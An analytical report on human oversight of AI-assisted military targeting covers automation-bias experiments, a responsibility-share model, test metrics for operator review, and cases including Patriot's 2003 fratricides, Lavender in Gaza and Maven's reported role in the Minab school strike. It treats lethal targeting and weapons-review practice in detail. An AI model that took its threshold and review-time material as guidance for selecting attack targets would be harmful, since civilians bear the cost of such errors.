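In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds people could check the correct answer from the image.

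| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for an assessor because it estimates how often a wrong suggestion changes someone's mind. The cadets behaved roughly as a programme would want its operators to. Their rate of switching after a wrong suggestion was less than half the public's, even after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference to them.

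The last row is probably weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it looks, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice agreed with the participant's first answer. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 1,560 rounds, which is close to the 1,592 in the paper's table. If so, someone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would count as having rejected the advice.

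The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, but training may not be the cause. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets gave a first answer before seeing any advice. An operator who opens an image already marked "tank, 0.84" has no first answer to defend, so the cadets might have followed wrong labels more often if they had seen them from the start.

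*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which participants identified threats and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. This advice reduced their accuracy by about 20% in both simulations. Participants whose first answer was wrong were less confident and changed it more readily. Participants were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilian allies than one of enemies, which suggests that people may be less likely to follow bad advice to attack than bad advice to hold fire.

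### An aid that answers "unknown"

Some infantry identification aids come closer to referral, because they leave the doubtful cases to the soldier. A device on the rifle sends a signal to transponders on the helmets of friendly troops. If a transponder replies, the aid reports a friend. Otherwise it can only report "unknown", because the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

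How a soldier should treat "unknown" depends on what share of the people nearby are friends. Suppose one friendly transponder in ten fails. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, the aid shows "unknown" for 5 friends and 50 enemies, so about 9% of the unknowns are friends. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, it shows "unknown" for 9 friends and 10 enemies, so about 47% are friends. A soldier who learned to treat "unknown" as "enemy" in the first situation would shoot nearly as many friends as enemies in the second.

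Likewise, an operator who is told that the software is uncertain learns little without also knowing how often such cases turn out to be targets in that place. Providing this information takes little effort, and there is some evidence that this kind of openness helps. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that making an automated adviser more transparent helped people use its advice accurately, but feedback intended to correct their level of trust had no benefit.

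### Time pressure and reliance on advice

If operators accept more of the machine's labels when hurried, time pressure reduces human judgment even when the threshold and the number of referrals stay the same. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found a small increase in reliance on AI advice when people assessed tissue images under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, across 560 assessments. Confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so asking operators whether they feel rushed or unsure might not reveal the increased reliance.

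Army research on pilots supports this. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty aviators managed four simulated tasks at once. When performance on a task declined, the system suggested automating it. The aviators accepted these suggestions more often when they reported a higher workload. They used the automation equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, and their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. A trust survey is therefore very weak evidence of good oversight.

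Pressure may also reduce reliance on automation. Ranes and colleagues cite earlier studies indicating that people under heavy demands sometimes disengage automation because they feel more vulnerable or less in control. An operator in that state might reject correct labels or stop looking at the software's output. On balance, pressure seems to increase acceptance, but the measured effects are modest and neither of the two experiments above involved approving an attack.

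Fatigue may also affect how much operators trust a target identification aid. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 military drone operators an aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate and asked them to verify its detections. The difference in accuracy did not produce the intended difference in trust, but the most tired operators reacted strongly, trusting the better aid more and the worse aid less than their rested colleagues did. This is only tentative evidence, because the 22 operators were divided by both aid and level of fatigue.

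### Students, online workers and trained crews

Much of this research tests people who don't operate weapons. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, recruited online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Such studies can show a general tendency, such as relying on advice when a task is hard, but they can't measure a weapon crew's error rate.

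Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a reasonable stand-in for operators, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The West Point results weaken that argument, since cadets did much better at the task and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Cadets are a closer match to operators, but they are students who spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for very little course credit.

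Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study of mammogram readings in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss something the automation had not flagged. Selective referral could lead to the second kind of mistake, because operators may come to assume that any identification the system has not referred is correct.

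Experiments with trained personnel tend to be small. Besides the 17 aviators and 22 drone operators, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested twelve soldiers on hurried decisions about whether to engage friends or threats. None of these experiments measured how trained crews handle a stream of cases referred by a weapon, so a programme has to test its own operators.

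### Measuring the human share of the outcome

An operator can approve every attack and still have almost no influence on what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model puts a number on that influence. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome has probability *p* of happening, its entropy in bits is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

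Entropy is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Let *Y* be the software's recommendation and *Z* be what the weapon finally does. The human share is then:

Share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty remains for someone who knows the software's recommendation. Any remaining uncertainty must come from the operator.

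Suppose an operator receives 100 cases. The software recommends attacking in 50 and holding fire in the other 50, and the operator accepts every recommendation. Anyone who knew the recommendations could have predicted all 100 decisions, so the top line is 0 and the human share is 0%. The operator still made 100 decisions, and the record shows human approval for every attack.

| Recommendations the operator reverses | Human share |
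|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in each group of 50 | 14% |
| 5 in each group of 50 | 47% |
| 25 in each group of 50 | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. An operator who tosses a coin for every case reverses about half of the recommendations and gets a share of 100%. The model measures only how much the operator influences the outcome, so a low share is a warning sign, but an operator with a high share may still judge the cases badly.

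The formula also needs cases with different recommendations. In the operation with 300 referred objects, the software labelled every one a target. If the operator approves them all, the outcome never varies, so both entropies are 0 and the share is undefined. If the operator rejects one, the share is 100%, because a constant label accounts for none of the variation in outcomes. An assessor given such a figure should ask which recommendations it covers.

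Douer and Meyer combine the model with signal detection theory to estimate the human share for a weapon that nobody has used yet. The theory rates an observer's ability to tell targets from other objects as the distance, in standard deviations, between the two groups' average readings. The human share fell below 20% when the software's rating was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero at more than three times. These figures assume a rational operator who weighs errors as the designers do and knows how good the software is.

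The model gives selective referral some support. Software is weakest on the cases it refers, so a person's share should be larger there than when a person approves every case, unless the same branches or haze hinder the person just as much. But the calculation assumes that the operator and the software observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object. If both work from one infrared image, the operator has less to contribute than the model predicts.

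The model also ignores time. It gives the same share to an operator who must approve an attack and one who can only veto it, because both have the final say. But a veto is clearly worth less when the operator has fifteen seconds to respond and three other cases waiting.

Influence also affects how responsible people feel. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model in a laboratory and found that the share of responsibility it predicted correlated with both how much participants actually contributed and how responsible they felt. Operators may well notice when their approval changes nothing, and take less care as a result.

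### Where people add something

Human review can still be useful. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share in the outcome when they contribute something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. For example, an operator may know from the radio that engineers are towing a captured tank along the road. Attacking that tank would be a mistake even if the software labelled it correctly, whatever the confidence score. A programme can encourage such contributions by giving operators maps, other sensors, a line to nearby units and enough time to use them.

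Training may help too. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who had done poorly in practice made better use of AI advice as their AI background increased, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends addressing training, design and organisational processes together. A research review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. A highlighted outline labelled "turret detected" might therefore do harm if it discourages an operator from looking for the turret.

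All these measures take time. Three operators handling 300 referrals can spend 72 seconds on each, which is too little time to record a first answer, check a second sensor and call a patrol. The benefits of good design therefore depend on staffing.

### What a reviewer should measure

Accounts of review times in Gaza are disputed, which is a reason to insist that programmes log them. The logged time should run from when an operator opens a case to when they answer, excluding the wait in the queue. Those assessing a programme need the whole distribution of times, particularly for the busiest periods, because an average can hide very short reviews. For example, half of the reviews could take four minutes and the other half five seconds. To find out how short a review can safely be, testers can vary the time limit and see where accuracy starts to fall.

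The rate at which operators disagree with the machine is almost as easy to collect. In the example, perfect operators would reject 50 of the 300 referred objects, or 17%. If the real operators reject only 6, they must have approved at least 44 non-targets. This calculation works only if the scores below the threshold are well calibrated. Reviewers should also compare quiet and busy periods within each band of scores. If the rejection rate for objects scored 0.70 falls from 30% to 10% as the queue grows, operators have probably stopped examining some of them.

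A normal rejection rate doesn't prove that operators are rejecting the right objects, since rejecting 50 tanks would also produce a rate of 17%. Testers therefore need to plant cases whose correct answers they know but the operators don't. The planted cases should look like ordinary referrals and arrive while operators are handling the planned workload. Testers should use them only in exercises, or in a system where approving one cannot release a weapon.

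Planted cases must include both targets and non-targets, with separate results for each. If they were all non-targets, an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. By the rule of three, if operators approve none of 60 planted non-targets, their true rate of wrongful approval could still be about 5%.

The most informative test compares the accuracy of the software alone, operators who don't see its label and operators who do, using similar planted cases for each. If operators with the label do no better than the software alone, their review adds delay but not accuracy. If they do worse than operators without the label, automation bias is a likely cause, and the programme should change the display or the training before it considers changing the threshold.

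These results hold only for the mix of cases and the workload in the test. A programme that may lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 during an operation needs to test its operators at both settings.

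## Checking how review time and thresholds changed in combat

Testers can set an operator's workload and time limit, but they can't easily reproduce the pressure of a commander demanding more targets or of expecting missiles within minutes. Among fielded systems, the public record is fullest for the Patriot air-defence system, Israel's Lavender and the US Maven Smart System. They are evidence of how review times and thresholds change under such pressure. But no source shows that any of them referred only low-confidence identifications to operators, so an assessor should not accept them as precedents for doing so.

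| System | Arrangement | Documented | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Veto arrangement in automatic mode | A largely automatic protocol and the loss of two friendly aircraft | Little, though the detailed findings are secret |
| Lavender, Gaza | Decision-support tool | The Israeli military's use of automatic tools to produce targets quickly | Reviews of 20 seconds and a cut-off that moved with demand |
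| Maven, Iran, 2026 | Decision-support tool | Its use in choosing targets and weapons | Its part in the strike on a school in Minab |

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's computers classify objects in the air and show the results to the crew as icons. According to MIT Technology Review, the system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to tell friend from foe. In automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it.

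During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged that Patriot destroyed eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

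The Board's public summary omits how many seconds either crew had and whether a person ordered the shots, and the full report is secret. If the crews fired on the system's recommendation, then full approval was in place at that moment and also failed.

Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on only about one in 20,500 coalition sorties (two losses in about 41,000). The Board noted that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could cause a loss. But there were only nine enemy missiles to engage, so friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. Confidence scores similarly overstate the chance that an identification is correct when targets are rarer than in testing. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported nine intercepts out of nine, and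 an assessor given only that figure would not know that 18% of US engagements were against friendly aircraft.

The Board identified several failings. The friend-or-foe signals worked very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a design would suit heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Crews were therefore using an emergency procedure while many friendly aircraft were flying.

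Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, traced the losses to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest, with little thought about whether people could do that job. Selective referral divides the work much as Patriot's designers did. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Patriot units taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

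Both reviews led to calls for more human control. The Board recommended a protocol that gave operators more oversight of major system actions, and training on confusing scenarios with surprises. Hawley's team wanted soldiers, not the automated system, to make the final decision on whether to fire. The Army then developed a software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the problems, and involved Hawley's team in its operational test.

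Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as structured airspace, but not in ground combat. He led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and his case about ground combat is persuasive. Patriot's record suggests that he is too optimistic about the air, and it is also a reason for caution about the exemption in Directive 3000.09 for defences against time-critical and saturation attacks. An assessor should ask what else will be in the sky when no such attack is under way.

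### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender rates people, so it is not ATR. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it rates each Palestinian from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to a militant group, and a high rating makes someone a potential target. Officers then approved the targets, so the cut-off for a high rating determined which people they reviewed.

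Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, using anonymous sources. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes its main claims. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

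At 20 seconds per person, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. If the 10% error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 were errors. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no role in any militant group.

Sources also told +972 that the army lowered the cut-off rating on days when too few people met it, while commanders pressed for more targets. This is the clearest public allegation that demand for targets lowered a threshold in combat. If it is true, the 10% figure is also doubtful, because lower ratings would presumably mean more misidentifications.

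The army reportedly loosened its limit on civilian deaths at the same time. Two sources in the full article, archived by the AI Incident Database, said the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked. Previously, it had not authorised any civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants.

The Israeli military disputes the article. It had acknowledged the previous November that it used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace, and Nover notes that it did not deny that Lavender exists. But in a reply quoted in the AI Incident Database, it "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says that under its rules analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. This rule does not show how long the examinations took, which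 only logs of review times could settle, so both the military's account of its rules and the sources' account of the practice could be accurate.

Later reporting supports the claim about speed better than the claim about the cut-off. Drawing on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems, The Washington Post reported the argument that automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that the military appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties. That threshold is separate from Lavender's rating. Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed Gaza briefly in a March podcast, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, thought AI had probably let Israel strike more targets than its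 military could responsibly process, but he gave no new figures.

### Maven's staffing, speed and accuracy

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, and AI marks possible targets on it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select a marked target, compare the available weapons and order the strike on the same screen. Maven is a decision-support tool because people choose the targets, but few steps now separate proposing a target from attacking it. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reports that General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system. If the Pentagon took the same view, Directive 3000.09 would apply to Maven.

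*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. The corps demonstrated that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets that people chose and those they dismissed. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Not everyone in a targeting cell makes such decisions, so those who do would have less time.

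A book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, reviewed in Kraus's article, reports that during the war in Ukraine the corps used Maven to pass Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could have been automation bias, but quick acceptance was reasonable if the detections were plainly correct, and one officer's recollection doesn't establish whether they were.

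Published accuracy figures are old. *Project Maven*, the wider programme that produced the software, first used its algorithms in Somalia in 2017, and more than half of their early detections were wrong. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in later tests Maven identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the corps. Its training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. Soldiers told Probasco's team that changing weather had also reduced performance, and developers then improved the algorithm. Manson says that early in the Ukraine war the AI was not adapted to snow or tanks, so the military gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain it overnight.

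According to every account CSIS found, the software has improved a great deal since then, so an assessor should not use 60% as an estimate of today's accuracy. A success rate at finding objects also does not show how many of the software's detections were false, which matters more for wrongful attacks. The old figures do show that quick fixes in wartime were part of how Maven worked. Each overnight retraining produced a new version that testers had examined only briefly, if at all.

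### The operations against Iran in 2026

The US air and missile campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson put the total at about 6,000 within ten days and 7,800 by 27 March.

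The opening rate of a thousand strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target, because many people can review targets at once and planners had chosen some targets beforehand. The pace also fell to about 100 targets a day after the first ten days, so an assessor should request the logs from the busiest hours.

Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, as saying that AI tools sift through large amounts of data in seconds but that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. His statement does not cover how long those decisions take. Manson thinks such assurances are insufficient. She wants the military to disclose how short the decision cycles became, whether people had enough time, and whether they would doubt the machine or themselves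 first.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from 150 to 175. Most of the dead were children.

News organisations largely agree that an intelligence error was the main cause. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States was responsible and that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. A US official and another source confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to a US strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. The school had once been inside the compound of an Iranian naval base. A wall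 had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website.

Accounts of AI's part have changed over the year:

- **March:** Sources blamed people working from old information rather than AI, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- **July:** Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings included alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
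- **September:** Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the contributing factors, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the investigation under a headline that goes further than its contents.
- **October:** The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes reported this alongside Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

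The Los Angeles Times also found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the people choosing targets missed the note because their systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

These accounts are compatible. If Maven recommended the site from an old record and nobody checked the record, then bad data, the software and hurried people all contributed. The evidence for outdated data is much stronger than the evidence for AI's role, which comes from anonymous officials describing a review that the Pentagon has not released. In July the Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting after more than 120 days, and in late October EconoTimes described the inquiry as unpublished. An assessor can say that AI reportedly contributed to the strike, but not that it caused it.

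According to these reports, the mistake was in the record of what the building was for. None describes a recognition error of the kind a confidence score measures, so a high threshold would not have sent the case to an operator.

The alerts that CNN's sources described are the closest equivalent to referral in these cases. The platform flagged doubtful information for people to check. If the sources are right, officials went ahead without checking, which has the same effect as a system that fires by default when a referral times out. A programme that relies on referrals should therefore be able to show that nobody can skip one to save time, or at least that skipping one requires a named officer's approval.

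### Whether human approval is enough

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio. Their testimony is expert opinion, but the Lavender allegations and the reports on Minab give it some support, since people reportedly approved the attacks in both cases. The warning applies even more strongly to selective referral, which would remove this approval for identifications above the threshold.

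The evidence that demand for targets lowers thresholds is thin, since it rests on the anonymous sources who described Lavender's cut-off. Manson reports a deliberate loosening in US planning for a war in the Pacific. Once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, planners might treat everything in it as hostile and accept algorithms that cannot tell one ship from another. A looser standard chosen in advance for one area is easier to defend than one that changes because a unit has run out of targets, because lawyers and senior officials can examine it first. It still depends on every civilian boat having heard the warning and been able to leave.

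More accounts describe shrinking reviews, including the 20-second reviews in Gaza, the officer's rapid acceptances and the checks that officials reportedly skipped before Minab. All of these accounts come from interviews, not logged times. They are consistent with the queueing models and laboratory experiments, so an assessor can reasonably expect reviews to shorten when cases outnumber the people available. An assessor can't use them to estimate by how much.

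Patriot is the best-documented example of an emergency mode becoming routine, because official inquiries examined it. Similar pressure can affect the review of a weapon before anyone uses it. In a memorandum dated 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum concerns safety reviews, radio frequencies and similar approvals, not decisions about individual targets. When drones are attacking a base, both delay and a wrong engagement carry real risks.

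### The case that speed frees time for review

Defenders of Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. Colonel Drew Cukor, who founded the project, said that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgment, because the software gathers the data and lets people validate its labels quickly. The volume of data also makes some automation hard to avoid. An executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images.

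Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, 97 to gather data and 3 to analyse it, and software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes. The analyst could now spend 90 minutes judging each target, or could keep spending 3 minutes on each and handle more than seven targets in the same time. Which happens depends on how many targets the commander demands. CSIS presents the tenfold rise in targets as Maven's achievement, which suggests that much of the saved time went into striking more targets. To show otherwise, a programme would need to report the minutes of analysis per target before and after it introduced the software.

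Some supporters argue that AI also catches human mistakes. During one US raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, according to Kraus. A member of the Maven team claimed that earlier use of the technology would have saved the ten civilians whom a US drone killed in Kabul in 2021. Nobody can test that claim, and Kraus considers the overall effect of automation on civilian deaths unclear.

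Ramos's experience supports using AI to assist people. In 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded by their own side. He thinks that software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, but that a person should still make the decision. His mistake resembles an unseen error, because every source agreed and so nothing prompted him to check again. Selective referral would not help in such a case. Software that searched for evidence against confident identifications would protect people better.

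### What the public cannot know

No public source gives the confidence threshold at which Maven marks an object for an analyst, or shows whether that threshold changed between the exercises and the first day of the Iran campaign. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a rise in targets came from better software, more data or a lower threshold. They also cannot calculate how often people rejected the software's proposals, or whether low-scoring proposals received longer reviews. Probasco left out details of how the system works because the military was still using it. Kraus notes that the programme's budget is classified and that the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

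Congress can demand some of this information. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. An assessor with security clearance could start by comparing the thresholds and review times from the last exercise with those from the busiest day of combat.

Clearance may not be enough, because some of the records may not exist. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, the Department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths. If a military cannot tell whether software helped choose a target, it cannot reconstruct the confidence score, the threshold or the time a person spent on the decision.

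## Checking the threshold against the law-of-war rule on doubt

Lawyers who review a weapon under Directive 3000.09 have to apply the law-of-war rule on doubtful targets, whatever confidence threshold the engineers chose. The rule sets no numerical threshold, and it covers much more than the type of vehicle the sensor has found.

### What Additional Protocol I requires

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Three of its articles matter most for uncertain identifications:

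- Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one.
- Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.
- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

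Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. ATR mainly provides evidence about an object's nature. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a farmhouse can qualify only through its location, purpose or use, which its shape does not show.

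Article 52(3) may not cover vehicles. Nasu and Watts (2023), in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, argue that it does not cover means of transport in general, because these are not normally devoted to civilian purposes alone. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects that the article does not cover. The disagreement rarely matters for a truck, because it usually has a driver, whom Article 50(1) protects in case of doubt.

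### Which states have accepted the rule, and on what terms

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, including Britain, France, Australia, Denmark and Norway. The United States, Israel and India are not. Only the parts of the Protocol that have become customary law bind states outside the treaty. Customary law forms from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

Experts disagree about whether the rule on doubt is customary. Boothby (2023), in a commentary for Articles of War, thinks the part on objects is customary. Nasu and Watts call the matter unsettled and point out that the Red Cross's large study of customary law does not list the presumption as a rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, accepts the rule for persons but reports that its experts could not agree about objects.

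Some parties have also narrowed the rule. The British military manual applies it only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed information from all available sources. When they ratified the Protocol, Britain and France stated that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. Norway's manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. A coalition could therefore apply several standards to one weapon, so an assessor should ask which states will operate it.

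### The US position since July 2023

When first issued in 2015, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption might require more certainty than is possible in war and might encourage defenders not to separate themselves from civilians.

The Department reversed this position on 31 July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, explains that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the Department's General Counsel, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the Manual gives the Department's views, not necessarily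 those of the whole government.

Commanders may still attack with some doubt. They must decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. Good faith means an honest belief that the target is a military objective. Speculation is not enough, and the Manual gives the example of a man of military age about whom nothing else is known. Officers reportedly checked Lavender's targets by confirming that they were male, which would have added almost nothing by that standard.

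The US Manual is now broader on paper than the Protocol, a treaty the United States never joined. Nasu and Watts object that the Manual makes protection the starting point for every decision, while the Protocol's rule applies only when there is doubt. The Manual's presumption also covers all objects, including trucks. So if no operator reviews a vehicle, the software's label and the commander's earlier information about the area must be enough to overcome the presumption.

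Voss (2023) judged in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* that the update had created confusion about how to implement it. Searches in early December 2026 found no later revision of these passages.

Staffing for the checks has changed more than the written rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) wrote in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon might partly restore its civilian-harm programme. An assessor should not assume that the staff named in a weapon's approval documents are still in their posts.

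### How much certainty the law demands

Lawyers broadly agree that the law requires more than speculation but less than absolute certainty. They describe the standard in between differently.

US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target was legitimate, a rule they called positive identification. Schmitt and Schauss accept the phrase "reasonable certainty" but dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty. They also warn that rules of engagement often demand more than the law for policy reasons. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

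The *HPCR Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, written by a group of experts, treats doubt about whether a person is a civilian as too great if it would cause a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances to hold back. This standard is close to the US Manual's "professional judgment", which takes into account the time and resources reasonably available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

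Other writers let the required certainty vary openly with what is at stake. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn borrows his levels from the American law on police searches:

| Target | Information Corn would require |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in fighting | More likely than not |
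| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Close to clear and convincing proof |

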